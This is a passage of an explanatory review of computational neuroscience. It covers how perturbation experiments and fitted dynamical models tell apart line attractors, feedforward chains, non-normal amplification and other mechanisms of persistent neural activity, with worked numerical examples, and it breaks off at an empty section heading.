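# Perturbation experiments that tell apart dynamical mechanisms with the same unperturbed activity

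## What it means for two mechanisms to produce the same activity

In a perturbation experiment on a neural network, the experimenter briefly changes the network's activity and observes how it evolves afterward. Neuroscientists use such experiments to find out how a circuit works when recordings alone are consistent with several explanations. Researchers who study artificial networks do much the same with activation interventions, in which they overwrite or add to a model's internal activity during a run. Most of the circuits discussed here hold information for a while, such as the direction of gaze or a movement that the animal has planned but not yet made.

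### A memory that outlasts its neurons

Holding the gaze steady is the simplest case. When a goldfish flicks its eyes to one side, a short burst of activity commands the movement. The eyes then stay at the new angle, and a group of neurons in the brainstem, the oculomotor integrator, keeps firing at a steady rate until the next flick. The rate depends roughly linearly on the angle. Major and Tank (2004) point out in *Persistent neural activity*, a review of such firing across the nervous system, that it needs neither vision nor any signal from the eye muscles. The brain therefore has to generate the firing internally.

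Steady firing that lasts for seconds is surprising because a single neuron retains its inputs only briefly. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) estimates that one neuron can typically add up its inputs over 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a suitable network can do so over roughly 1 to 100 seconds. Even with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, a decaying signal shrinks to less than a twenty-thousandth of its size after one second. Some mechanism must therefore keep renewing the activity, and a steady firing rate is compatible with several candidates.

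An integrator is any system whose state is the running sum of its past inputs, whatever mechanism produces that sum. Each eye-movement command adds to the sum or subtracts from it, and the sum stays constant between commands.

### State space, flow and attractors

The activity of two neurons at any moment can be drawn as a point on a plane, with one neuron's firing rate on each axis. This plane is the state space, in which each point is one pattern of activity across all units of the network. A larger network's state space has one dimension per neuron, which for a vertebrate microcircuit means somewhere between a hundred and ten million dimensions by Khona and Fiete's count. As the activity changes, the point traces a path called the trajectory. The unperturbed trajectory is the path it takes when no experimenter interferes.

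We can draw a small arrow at every spot on the page, including spots the dot never visits, to show which way and how fast the dot would move from there. These arrows make up the flow field. A recording shows only the arrows along the path the activity took. Two networks can have the same arrows along that path but different arrows everywhere else.

An attractor is the smallest set of states to which all nearby states flow. The simplest kind, a discrete attractor, is a single stable state. The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) uses a rolling ball to explain the difference between discrete and continuous attractors. With two discrete attractors, the ball falls into one of two valleys, while on flat ground, which represents a continuous attractor, it stays where it started. A line attractor, the kind that matters most here, is more like a long gutter with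 a level floor. The ball can rest anywhere along the floor, and it rolls back down if nudged up the side. In state space, a line attractor is a line of states at which activity stays put and to which it returns when pushed off sideways. A push along the line is called an on-line perturbation, and a push across it is called an off-line perturbation. Many papers use "on-manifold" and "off-manifold" instead, where a manifold is a line, surface or higher-dimensional shape in state space.

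The gutter picture is helpful but limited. Khona and Fiete describe this sort of energy landscape for networks with symmetric connections, where neuron A affects neuron B exactly as strongly as B affects A. Many networks lack this symmetry. In some of them, activity grows for a while before it dies away, even though silence is the only attractor, and that is hard to picture as a ball rolling downhill. Such temporary growth is called non-normal amplification when it happens in a stable network because one activity pattern drives another.

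All of this relies on two simplifications, which Khona and Fiete state explicitly. The first is that firing rates describe the network's state well enough for the theorist to ignore ion levels, channel states and the rest of the cell's chemistry. The second is that the network is effectively autonomous, meaning that any outside inputs are constant over time and do not favour some of the candidate attractor states over others. Several of the disputes about mechanism are about whether one of these simplifications holds.

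### Seung's hypothesis

In *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, Seung (1996) proposed that the persistent firing patterns of the oculomotor integrator form "an attractive line of fixed points" in its state space. A fixed point is a state at which activity stays constant, and each gaze angle corresponds to one point on the line. A movement command shifts the state along the line to a new point, where it stays after the command ends.

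On this account, positive feedback sustains the activity. The neurons excite one another, or inhibit their own inhibitors, just enough to replace what leaks away. Major and Tank stress that the feedback must be precise, because too much makes the activity run away and too little lets it decay quickly. Seung argued that learning could tune the feedback to the required precision in both linear and nonlinear networks.

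The line-attractor hypothesis for the oculomotor integrator came from reinterpreting existing data, which did not rule out other explanations. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, showed that a "plethora" of line-attractor models exists for this circuit, so someone who accepts the hypothesis still has to choose among them.

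### The rival mechanisms

A feedforward chain keeps a signal for a limited time by passing it from stage to stage, without feedback. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) showed that such a chain can be a perfect integrator of its inputs. It also showed that a network with many recurrent connections can work as such a chain, where each stage is a pattern of activity across the whole network. Finding loops in the wiring therefore does not show that the loops hold the memory.

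Discrete attractors can also look like a line attractor. Two attractors would never look continuous, but a long row of shallow ones might if they are closer together than the recording can resolve.

A leaky network with an outside input can produce the same activity. Without that input, the network's activity fades about as fast as that of its individual neurons. If another region sends it an input that ramps up steadily and then holds, the network's activity does the same, but the memory is held outside the network. Khona and Fiete point out more generally that when the inputs to a circuit vary along only a few dimensions, the circuit's states will too, whatever its internal wiring.

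In the last rival mechanism, single cells sustain their own firing without the network. Major and Tank describe neurons from the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus, that kept firing after a brief pulse of current even when drugs had blocked fast transmission between cells. A single neuron could fire steadily at up to about 12 different rates. The neurons were in tissue slices bathed in a chemical that mimics acetylcholine, so it was reasonable to doubt that the mechanism mattered in a living animal.

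There is now better evidence that it does, at least in the hippocampus. In *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial representations during working memory*, Saber Marouf, Reboreda and colleagues (2026) used a virus to reduce TRPC4, an ion channel that lets single cells keep firing, in the mouse hippocampus. The mice then did a maze task with a 30-second delay. Some cells in control animals fired for the whole delay, while most cells in treated animals stopped within 7.5 seconds. The treated mice chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the controls. This is strong evidence that the channel contributes to persistence, but weaker evidence against feedback between cells, because neurons that are less able to keep firing on their own would also weaken any feedback loop they belong to. Major and Tank had already guessed that the two mechanisms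 work together in many higher brain areas.

### Three senses of "same activity"

When someone claims that two of these mechanisms "produce the same activity", the claim can mean three rather different things.

In the weakest sense, two mechanisms produce the same activity if they produce the same behaviour, or the same readout. Suppose a chain has ten stages, each of which fires for half a second and then passes the signal to the next. If all ten stages drive a muscle equally strongly, it receives constant input for five seconds, just as it would from ten neurons that all fired steadily at a tenth of the rate. Recording the neurons is enough to tell the two mechanisms apart, without any perturbation.

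That works for the pure cases, but real recordings tend to show a mixture of steady, ramping and fading cells, which theorists on either side can account for. Wang argues in *50 years of mnemonic persistent activity* that an attractor model is compatible with firing that varies over time within part of the state space. Time-varying cells are therefore weak evidence against attractors.

In a stricter sense, two mechanisms produce the same activity if their trial-averaged trajectories match. Experimenters usually repeat a trial many times and average the results, because single neurons are noisy. Suppose one network's activity climbs smoothly over a second, while another's jumps from low to high at a random moment within that second, with every moment equally likely. After a few hundred trials, the two averages are the same straight ramp. Here too, more recording can help, if the experimenter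 records enough neurons at once to follow the activity on individual trials.

In the strictest sense, two mechanisms produce the same activity if every unit follows the same full trajectory on every trial. For example, one network may be a true integrator, while another is leaky but receives outside input that replaces exactly what it loses at each moment. For any path the first network takes, some input will make the second follow it, as the next section shows. More undisturbed recording from the same neurons therefore cannot tell the two apart. Recording from the region that supplies the input might, but not very reliably, because a region that only receives a copy of the running sum can look very much like one that supplies it.

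This third kind of sameness strictly applies only to models, because nobody records every neuron of a mammalian circuit on every trial. Actual disputes fall between the second sense and the third. The closer a dispute is to the third, the more settling it depends on driving the network into states it would not reach on its own.

### The tools

The oldest perturbation method is current injection, in which an electrode drives current into one neuron. Major and Tank report that when experimenters did this to integrator neurons in awake goldfish, the cells changed their firing during the pulse and returned to their previous firing afterwards. This counts against a persistence mechanism near the cell body, but there could still be one in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. The result reveals little about which network mechanism is at work, because perturbing one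 neuron among many barely changes the network's position in state space.

Silencing means temporarily switching off the activity of a group of neurons. Researchers once did this by cooling the tissue or injecting a drug, but both methods are slow and imprecise, and they now mostly use light. In optogenetics, the experimenter introduces a gene for a light-sensitive protein into the neurons. Depending on the protein, light then makes those neurons fire or keeps them quiet, with millisecond precision. The light is hard to aim, however, because an optical fibre illuminates every neuron within reach that carries the protein. The direction in which the state moves therefore depends on the anatomy of the tissue.

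Holographic stimulation solves much of this problem. It splits a two-photon laser beam into many small spots and aims each one at a chosen neuron. Each spot excites the light-sensitive protein only close to its focus. An experimenter who has already recorded what each neuron does can then pick a set of neurons that should push the state along the suspected line, or a set that should push it across the line.

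Major and Tank asked for something like this in 2004. They suggested that a definitive test of feedback might be to remove or stimulate a precisely chosen part of the network and see what the remaining neurons did.

Fitting a dynamical model involves no intervention. The researcher adjusts a flexible equation for the flow field until its trajectories match the recorded ones, then looks for attractors in the result. The data constrain the flow field only near the paths that the activity took, and elsewhere the fit depends on the kind of equation the researcher chose. A fitted line attractor is therefore best read as a prediction about how the activity would respond to a perturbation.

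### What counts as evidence for an attractor

Khona and Fiete list four predictions that a circuit should meet before anyone says it has attractor dynamics, though the fourth applies only to integrators.

| Prediction | What an experimenter should see | Does it need a perturbation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-dimensional states | Activity stays on or near a small set of states, such as a line or ring | No |
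| Return | Activity flows quickly back to that set after a displacement | Yes, artificial or natural |
| Invariance | The set of states and the relations between cells persist over time, across conditions and without tuned input | Not a push on the neurons, but someone has to change the conditions |
| Isometry | Equal steps in the outside variable take up equal lengths of state space | No |

Only the second requires the activity itself to be displaced, and an experimenter need not cause the displacement. For the head-direction circuit, which works as an internal compass, Khona and Fiete count it as met when the activity naturally leaves the ring of states and then returns.

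They put the most weight on the third, which they call the "essential, defining prediction", because the first two don't rule out outside input. A circuit that receives low-dimensional input can meet the first prediction, and it can also meet the second, because any sideways push decays in a leaky network too. Testing in the dark or during sleep removes the tuned input, so a circuit that depends on it should lose its states. This is a good test against the outside-input explanation, but it seems less decisive against a chain, since fixed feedforward wiring could produce the same ordered states in the light and in the dark.

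Khona and Fiete also briefly mention a test for where in the brain an attractor is located. If a region generates the attractor dynamics, or lies upstream of the region that does, pushing its activity *along* the set of attractor states should cause a shift that lasts after the push ends. If the region only reads out the memory, the shift should fade. A lasting shift is strong evidence that the perturbed region feeds into the memory or holds it. A shift that fades is harder to interpret, because the memory may leak, or an intact memory upstream may overwrite the change.

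## Why a perturbation separates models that share an unperturbed trajectory

A circuit's flow field can be written as a rule, x' = F(x, t), where x is the state, x' is its rate of change, and t allows for outside input that changes over time. An unperturbed recording shows F only at the states the activity visited, at the times it visited them, so many different rules can fit the recording equally well.

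Any network with internal dynamics f(x) will exactly follow any smooth path through its state space if it starts on the path and its input at each moment equals the path's rate of change minus f at that point. A leaky network with the right input can therefore match the activity of a true integrator neuron for neuron.

Suppose the experimenter pushes the activity off the path by a small amount d. The displacement then changes at the rate d' = F(x + d, t) − F(x, t), which is approximately J d, where J is the derivative of F with respect to the state. J is a number in a one-unit network and an N-by-N matrix in a network of N units. Each entry of the matrix gives the effect of a small change in one unit on the rate of change of another.

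The outside input cancels out of this equation because it appears in both terms of the subtraction. This holds as long as the input only adds to the dynamics and the perturbation does not change it. The difference between a perturbed and an unperturbed run therefore depends only on the circuit's own dynamics, whereas an unperturbed recording reflects both the dynamics and the input.

Researchers can calculate J for an artificial network from its equations, without perturbing it. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* describes the usual method, which is to find a state where activity barely changes and then scale the connections by each neuron's sensitivity to input at that state. Nobody has the equations for an animal's brain, so experimenters have to perturb it to learn about J.

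### One path, three rules

Suppose a recorded firing rate starts at 0 and levels off at 1, following x(t) = 1 − e^(−t), with time measured in units of one neuron's time constant. This curve can be produced by a leaky unit with constant input, an integrator that receives a decaying burst of input, or an unstable unit whose input starts at +1 and drops towards −1, which limits its growth.

The table shows how each model responds to a push of 0.2 and to a clamp, in which the experimenter holds the activity at a chosen level for a while and then releases it. Here the clamp holds x at 0 from t = 1 to t = 2.

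| Model | Rule | J | What remains of the push after 2 time units | Activity at t = 5 after the clamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky | x' = −x + 1 | −1 | 0.027 | 0.95 |
| Integrator | x' = e^(−t) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Unstable | x' = x + 2e^(−t) − 1 | +1 | 1.48 | −16.4 |

Without any intervention, all three would be at 0.99 at t = 5. After the clamp, the leaky unit climbs most of the way back because its input is still there. The integrator has lost its running sum and can add only the input that arrives after the release.

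The input to the unstable unit is contrived. An error of 0.001 in the unit's state would grow to more than 1 within seven time units, so ordinary noise would reveal the instability. But the leaky unit needs only a constant input and the integrator only a fading burst, and brains plausibly produce both. A push distinguishes these two models even though both inputs are plausible.

### Two networks with the same line attractor

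Models with more than one unit can also differ in their dynamics along directions in which the unperturbed activity never moves. For example, suppose two networks each have two units, with activities x and y.

- In the uncoupled network, x' = 0 and y' = −y. Its matrix is [[0, 0], [0, −1]].
- In the coupled network, unit y also drives unit x, so x' = 5y and y' = −y. Its matrix is [[0, 5], [0, −1]].

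Both networks hold the state (1, 0) indefinitely, because the extra connection transmits nothing while y is zero. They have the same line attractor, the set of all states with y = 0. Recording either network at rest, however long, would therefore reveal nothing about the connection. In any linear system, a trajectory never leaves what *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) calls its "visible subspace", and the experiment does not constrain the dynamics outside it.

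A perturbation that raises y by 0.1 decays to zero in both networks, so the activity returns to the line in both. It returns to x = 1.0 in the uncoupled network, but in the coupled network y drives x upward while it decays, and x ends at 1.5. An experimenter could therefore tell the networks apart by measuring where on the line the activity lands, but would get identical results by measuring only its distance from the line.

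The landing point follows from the quantity x + 5y. In the coupled network, its rate of change is 5y − 5y = 0, so it stays constant after the push. A push of 0.1 on y raises x + 5y by 0.5, and once y has decayed, the whole increase is in x.

The weights in that sum, (1, 5), are the network's selection vector, also called the left eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. An ordinary (right) eigenvector is a pattern of activity that the dynamics only stretch or shrink, at a rate given by its eigenvalue. The direction of the line, (1, 0), is the right eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, since activity along it neither grows nor decays. A left eigenvector is a set of weights for reading out the activity, chosen so that the weighted sum grows or decays without influence from anything else in the network.

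Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) give the general rule in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*. Near a line attractor, an input pulse i eventually moves the activity along the line by s · i, the sum of each component of the input times the matching component of the selection vector s. In the coupled network, s is (1, 5) and the pulse is (0, 0.1), so the activity moves by 1 × 0 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. In the uncoupled network, s is (1, 0), so the same pulse causes no lasting movement along the line.

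A matrix is normal if it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles, in which case its left and right eigenvectors point the same way. The coupled network's matrix is non-normal because its right eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (5, −1), are only about 11 degrees apart.

A push at right angles to the line has no lasting effect in a normal network, but it usually does in a non-normal one. In the coupled network, a push that raises y by 0.1 must also lower x by 0.5 to have no lasting effect, because x + 5y then stays the same.

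Trained networks use this freedom. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* describes artificial networks that learned to add up whichever of two inputs was relevant in the current context and ignore the other. The line attractor points in the same direction in both contexts, but the selection vector turns to be at right angles to the irrelevant input. That input still moves the activity, but the effect does not last.

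Khona and Fiete calculate that random noise across N neurons has only about √(K/N) of its length along an attractor with K dimensions, which is one hundredth for a line in a network of 10,000 neurons. Stimulating a random set of neurons is therefore almost entirely an off-line perturbation. If a large part of its effect still lasts, the network is probably non-normal, or it isn't a line attractor at all.

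### Growth in a stable network

In the coupled network, the increase in x is permanent. If x leaks too, so that x' = −x + 5y, the increase is temporary. After a push of 0.1 on y, x follows 0.5·t·e^(−t). It rises to 0.18 after one time unit, nearly twice the size of the push, and falls below 0.02 after five. This temporary growth is called non-normal amplification. Both eigenvalues are −1, so someone looking only at them would expect every push to shrink from the start.

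Non-normality doesn't guarantee such growth. *Non-normality, reactivity, and intrinsic stochasticity in neural dynamics* (2018) borrows the term "reactivity" from ecology to describe a displacement growing before it decays. Every reactive matrix is non-normal, but if the connection in the matrix above had strength 1 instead of 5, the matrix would still be non-normal and no displacement would grow.

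The one-way connection from y to x may look artificial. But a circuit with connections in every direction can have exactly the same dynamics. Take an excitatory population with rate E and an inhibitory population with rate I. Both leak, and each influences itself and the other with strength 2.5:

E' = −E + 2.5(E − I)

I' = −I + 2.5(E − I)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (E − I)' = −(E − I), so the difference between the rates decays to zero. Adding them gives (E + I)' = −(E + I) + 5(E − I), so the difference drives the sum with strength 5. These are the equations for y and x, with E − I in place of y and E + I in place of x.

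Murphy and Miller named this mechanism balanced amplification. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* treats it as one instance of a broader class of networks that briefly amplify some inputs. According to the review *Active filtering*, the response grows quickly when input arrives and dissipates quickly when it stops. By contrast, when a pattern is amplified by positive feedback onto itself, stronger amplification slows the network down.

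The size of the effect depends on which cells the perturbation reaches. *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* finds that this excitatory-inhibitory pair amplifies inputs most when they move the two populations in opposite directions. Inputs to one population alone have an intermediate effect, which is larger when that population is excitatory. Optogenetic experiments often target one class of cells, so a weak response to perturbing inhibitory cells alone is poor evidence that the circuit doesn't amplify inputs.

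### A chain that passes for an integrator

Goldman (2007) shows in *Integration as sequence detection in a feedforward neural integrator* that a chain of N stages with time constant τ can integrate its inputs almost perfectly for about Nτ. Each stage smooths and delays its input, so later stages peak later. A weighted sum of all the stages can stay level while the activity moves through them.

Suppose a chain has ten stages, each with a time constant of 1, and its output is the sum of their activities. If a unit pulse enters at stage k, the fraction that has moved on by exactly m stages after time t is t^m e^(−t)/m!, the Poisson probability of m with mean t. Activity leaves the sum only when it passes stage 10, so the output at time t is the probability that a Poisson count with mean t is at most 10 − k.

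By comparison, in a line attractor of ten units with uniform feedback, each unit leaks and receives a tenth of the total activity as input. The total therefore stays constant after a pulse, whichever unit the pulse enters.

| Where the unit pulse enters | Output at t = 2 | Output at t = 5 | Output at t = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain, stage 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Chain, stage 5 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
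| Chain, stage 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Line attractor, any unit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If natural inputs enter the chain at stage 1 and the animal needs the memory for no more than five time units, the two outputs differ by at most about 3%. A push on stage 8 makes them differ by 88%.

These two models share only their output, so recording every unit would also tell them apart. At t = 5, the chain's first stage has dropped to 0.007 and stages 5 and 6 are each at 0.18, while all ten units in the line attractor are close to 0.1. The perturbation is useful when the experimenter can record only the output, or a few units that might belong to either mechanism.

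### Recurrent networks that work as chains

The excitatory-inhibitory pair is a chain of two stages, though its wiring is fully recurrent. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* describes longer chains of this kind, in which the neurons excite and inhibit one another in every direction, but the activity patterns that serve as stages drive one another in only one direction. Goldman had already noted in 2007 that single neurons in such a network respond with mixtures of the stages' responses, which may not look like a delay line.

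The Schur decomposition recovers the hidden chain by rewriting a connection matrix W as Q T Qᵀ. The columns of Q are orthogonal patterns of activity, and T contains the connections between those patterns. All entries of T below the diagonal are zero, except in small blocks for patterns that oscillate in pairs. The diagonal entries give each pattern's feedback onto itself, and the entries above the diagonal give the feedforward connections from one pattern to another.

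Eigenvalues do not reflect the feedforward part of a network's connectivity. All ten eigenvalues of the ten-stage chain's connection matrix are zero. If they alone determined how long activity lasts, it would decay within about one time constant, but the network's output lasts nearly ten times as long.

Trained networks vary in how much they depend on these feedforward connections. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) trained small artificial networks to replay a sequence of eight symbols without further input. One network with 72 units replayed perfectly over 128 steps. Dräger computed its Schur form, deleted selected connections above the diagonal, and ran the network again with everything else unchanged.

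Deleting the connections among the weaker patterns, those with smaller eigenvalues, left accuracy at 1.00, but deleting the connections from the weaker patterns to the stronger ones cut it to 0.64 (chance is 0.5). Another network, whose matrix Dräger kept normal throughout training, also replayed perfectly and had almost none of these weaker-to-stronger connections. A network can therefore replay perfectly whether it relies on non-normal connections or has almost none.

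A connection that is harmless to delete in one task can be essential in another. In networks trained to generate sine waves, deleting the connections among the weaker patterns raised the error from 0.004 to about 2, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. Dräger suggests that some deletions do nothing because the activity never enters the directions in which those connections act. The same is true of the coupled network at rest, where the connection from y to x is idle. Dräger changed the weights rather than the activity, but pushing the activity into the unused directions should reveal such connections.

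### Pushes that cross a threshold

The equation d' = J d holds only for small pushes. In the rule x' = x − x³, activity has stable states at −1 and +1 and an unstable one at 0, which is the threshold between them. Near +1, J is −2, so a small push fades twice as fast as in the leaky unit above. A researcher who tried only small pushes could not distinguish this network from the linear rule x' = −2(x − 1), which has a single stable state.

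Large pushes have a different effect. Starting from +1, a push of −0.9 takes the activity to 0.1, and four time units later it is back at 0.98. A push of −1.1 takes it to −0.1, and in the same time it reaches −0.98, so a difference of 0.2 between the pushes leaves the activities almost 2 apart. No linear model does this, because in a linear model doubling the push always doubles the response.

To detect discrete attractors, an experimenter therefore has to vary the size of the push. This is also true for a long row of shallow attractors that resembles a line attractor, but there the thresholds are close together. The effect of a push too small to cross a threshold fades, while a somewhat larger push moves the activity to the next attractor. If every push the equipment can deliver reliably is bigger than the gap between attractors, the row will look continuous.

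### Rotations and hybrids

Besides line attractors and chains, networks can keep a memory through rotating activity. Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, used optimisation to find the linear networks that best keep two stimuli distinguishable after a delay, despite noise and with a penalty on firing. Attractor networks lost information exponentially after the stimulus ended. Chains kept it much better, but their energy use grew exponentially with the number of neurons. In the optimised networks, activity rotated through pairs of patterns and passed from one pair to the next. Ritter and Chadwick also report such rotations in recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex. The journal's editors call the evidence incomplete, citing the restriction to linear models and the limited comparison with rival models.

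In a rotating system, the displacement caused by a push changes sign over time, which never happens in a simple leaky unit or a line attractor. For example, if x is pushed by 0.2 under the rule x' = −0.1x − y and y' = x − 0.1y, the displacement a quarter of a turn later is 0.17, all of it in y. After half a turn, it is back in x at −0.15.

Some networks are both feedforward chains and line attractors. In *Cusps Enable Line Attractors for Neural Computation*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2017) simulated a feedforward chain of neuron populations in which timed pulses let each population fire in turn. Packets of activity travelled through 19 layers and roughly kept their height. Xiao and colleagues described each packet by its firing rate and the distribution of voltages across its neurons. Packets that started with different shapes quickly converged on a one-dimensional set of shapes, then changed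 very slowly along it.

That is approximately a line attractor, in a network without feedback between layers. Disturbing a packet's shape should have no lasting effect, but disturbing its height should. So feedback isn't needed for pushes off the line to fade and pushes along it to last, the pattern many people take as the signature of a line attractor. Timing would be the better test in this network. A push on a layer that the packet has already left should do nothing, because the pulse that lets that layer fire is over.

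### What each mechanism predicts

The next table lists these predictions. "On-line" means along the direction in which the recorded activity encodes the memory, whether or not a line attractor is responsible for it. The pushes are small unless the table gives a size, and the outside input is the same with and without the intervention. The clamp holds the whole population in a chosen state and then releases it.

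| Mechanism | On-line push | Off-line push | After a clamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line attractor, normal | Lasts at full size | Fades, and activity returns to the same point | Activity stays at the nearest point on the line |
| Line attractor, non-normal | Lasts at full size | Activity returns to the line, shifted by s · d | Activity settles on the line at a point that depends on s |
| Discrete attractors | Fades below the threshold, switches state above it | Fades unless it crosses a threshold | Activity settles in one of the stable states, depending on the clamped state |
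| Feedforward chain | Lasts longer the earlier the stage it reaches | Travels down the chain and may grow in the output | The imposed activity drains off the end |
| Stable network with non-normal amplification | Fades | The output grows, then fades | Activity returns to its resting level, possibly after a brief surge |
| Leaky network with outside input | Fades at the rate of the leak | Fades | Activity returns to the level that the input sets |
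| Rotating network | Moves into other patterns and returns with the opposite sign | The same | Rotation resumes from the clamped state |
| Single cells that sustain their own firing | Lasts if it changes the cells' internal state | Also lasts, since nothing restores the pattern | Old firing rates return if the clamp spared the internal state |

No single column separates all eight mechanisms. A small on-line push fades in both a leaky network and a network with discrete attractors. It lasts in both a line attractor and cells that sustain their own firing, but an off-line push would tell those two apart. The clamp is particularly good at exposing outside input, because only a memory stored elsewhere, perhaps in another brain area or in the chemistry inside the clamped cells, can restore what the clamp has erased.

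### What a push cannot settle

A push in one direction shows only how the network responds to changes in that direction. If the experimenter had pushed x instead of y in the coupled and uncoupled networks, both would have kept the change at full size, and the experiment would not have revealed the connection between the units. Measuring all of J in a network of N units takes N independent pushes, and in a nonlinear network J can differ at every point of the path. For a circuit of thousands of neurons, experimenters have to choose a few directions based on a hypothesis.

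Unrecorded areas cause a different problem. Suppose a recorded region follows x' = −x + z, where z is the steady activity of another region. After a push, x returns to z. One researcher might say that x is leaky and receives outside input, and another that z stores the memory and keeps correcting x. Both are describing the same equation, so no push on x can decide between them.

If the regions are connected in both directions, with z' = x − z, the two together form a line attractor. A push of 0.2 on x then falls to 0.1 and stays there, as z rises by 0.1. Because the push has changed the outside input, subtracting the unpushed run no longer cancels it. The experimenter therefore measures the dynamics of the whole loop, as seen in x. Pushing or silencing z would show that it is involved, but an experimenter would have to suspect z to try this.

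Finally, a strong perturbation can change the dynamics it is meant to measure. J depends on each neuron's sensitivity to input, which is almost zero in a neuron that the experimenter has silenced or driven to its maximum rate. While a large part of a circuit is silent, the rest operates with different feedback. When the perturbation ends, the activity may also start from a state that it never reaches naturally. Its recovery then reveals the flow in that part of state space, which may differ from the flow that maintains the memory in an undisturbed animal.

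## Simulations in which the true mechanism is known

When researchers fit a dynamical model to an animal's brain activity and find an attractor, they can't check the result against the true equations. In a simulation, they choose the equations, generate artificial recordings from them, and can test whether the fit recovers the right mechanism.

### A chain that looks like a line attractor

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated two networks that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor with symmetric connections. The other was a feedforward chain whose stages were activity patterns spread across the whole network, with an extra connection from every stage to the last. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables.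 They also gave the fitting procedure the exact input, which makes the problem easier than in most experiments.

Both fitted models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained a line attractor. Qian and colleagues identified it using a score from Nair and colleagues, who had argued for a line attractor in the hypothalamus. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between a model's longest and second-longest time constants, and anything above 1 counts as an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next one.

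This is the right answer for the line attractor network, although the fit underestimated how long the slow pattern lasts. It is wrong for the chain, whose eigenvalues are all zero, like those of the ten-stage chain in the previous section. The chain's time constants are therefore all equal, and its true score is 0.

### Where the false attractor comes from

A chain needs many stages to hold a signal for long, so a fitted model with five variables can't reproduce a long memory using a chain. It can reproduce the memory only if one of its patterns sustains itself, and the fitting procedure finds that solution.

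Qian and colleagues derived an exact formula for the best-fitting connections in linear networks driven by random noise. If an experimenter records only the last few neurons of a very long chain, the fitted connections approach those of a short chain in which the earliest recorded neuron also excites itself with strength 1, just enough to cancel its leak. In the real network, that neuron stays active for a long time because hundreds of unrecorded stages keep feeding it. The fitted network lacks those stages, so it uses self-excitation to keep the neuron active.

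The formula simplifies when the experimenter records one neuron and fits a one-unit model. If input from the rest of the network makes the neuron's variance V times what its own noise alone would produce, the fitted self-excitation is 1 − 1/V and the fitted time constant is V times the true one. For the last neuron of a 500-neuron chain, V is about 25.

The fitted unit has exactly the same variance as the real neuron, but three time units after a push on the last neuron, 5% of the displacement remains in the real chain, while the fitted model predicts 89%. In this case, pushing a single neuron and measuring the response after a short wait would reveal the error.

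### When a fit is right

Some partial recordings avoid this error. Qian and colleagues proved that if the original network is normal, the fitted eigenvalues stay within the range of the original ones, so the fit never produces a pattern slower than any in the real network. They also proved that a nearly perfect line attractor with symmetric connections will still look like a line attractor when most of its neurons are not recorded.

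A fitted model tends to contain a line attractor when the circuit has one, but also when the circuit is a long chain. Finding a line attractor in the fit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has one, though not finding one is better evidence that it doesn't, at least if the suspected attractor has symmetric connections.

Besides chains, Qian and colleagues tested low-rank networks, whose connection matrix has only a few independent columns and whose activity therefore stays close to a few dimensions. Their examples were non-normal, with every eigenvalue equal to zero. When 5% of the neurons were recorded, a rank-two network falsely appeared to have a line attractor, and a rank-three network falsely appeared to have a plane of nearly stable states.

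In nonlinear low-rank networks, some fitted models had stable states that the original lacked, and others had limit cycles, which are closed loops that activity keeps going around. Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods, and all of them got the attractors wrong. Adding 200 hidden units to the fitted network, to stand in for the missing neurons, didn't fix the problem either.

Recording more neurons helps in principle. With every neuron recorded and unlimited data, the formula returns the original connections exactly. But researchers usually choose the smallest number of hidden variables that accounts for most of the variance in the data. In the integrator simulations that number would be two at most, and a model that small has a false line attractor even when the recording includes the whole chain.

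Qian and colleagues conclude that the obvious way to validate an attractor is to perturb the activity directly. They do not say how precisely an experimenter would have to aim the stimulation to tell a line attractor from a chain. The required precision must depend on which stage of the chain the stimulation reaches.

### Fitting a model to perturbed activity

If unperturbed recordings can mislead a fit, the natural remedy is to include perturbed trials in the data. Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, developed a model for this purpose. A state-space model describes recorded activity with a small number of hidden variables, called latents. It has a rule for how the latents change and a map from the latents to the recorded neurons. The interventional version adds the experimenter's stimulation to the rule:

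x(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + noise

Here x is the list of latents, g is the circuit's own dynamics, and u is the stimulation. The matrix B specifies which latents each stimulation channel reaches and how strongly. The mask m has a 0 for each latent that the stimulation reaches at that moment and a 1 for each of the others. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

For example, suppose a pulse of strength 2 reaches only the first of two latents. The first latent then becomes 2 plus noise, whatever its value was before, while the second continues to follow g. This is called a hard intervention. It overwrites the latent, like a clamp that lasts one time step, whereas the pushes in the previous section's equations add to the existing activity.

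In Nejatbakhsh and Wang's version, g is linear, so it can describe a line attractor or a leaky network but not a network with two separate stable states. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to smooth nonlinear rules and to a wider range of maps from latents to neurons, as long as no two latent states produce the same neural activity.

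### What the theorems guarantee

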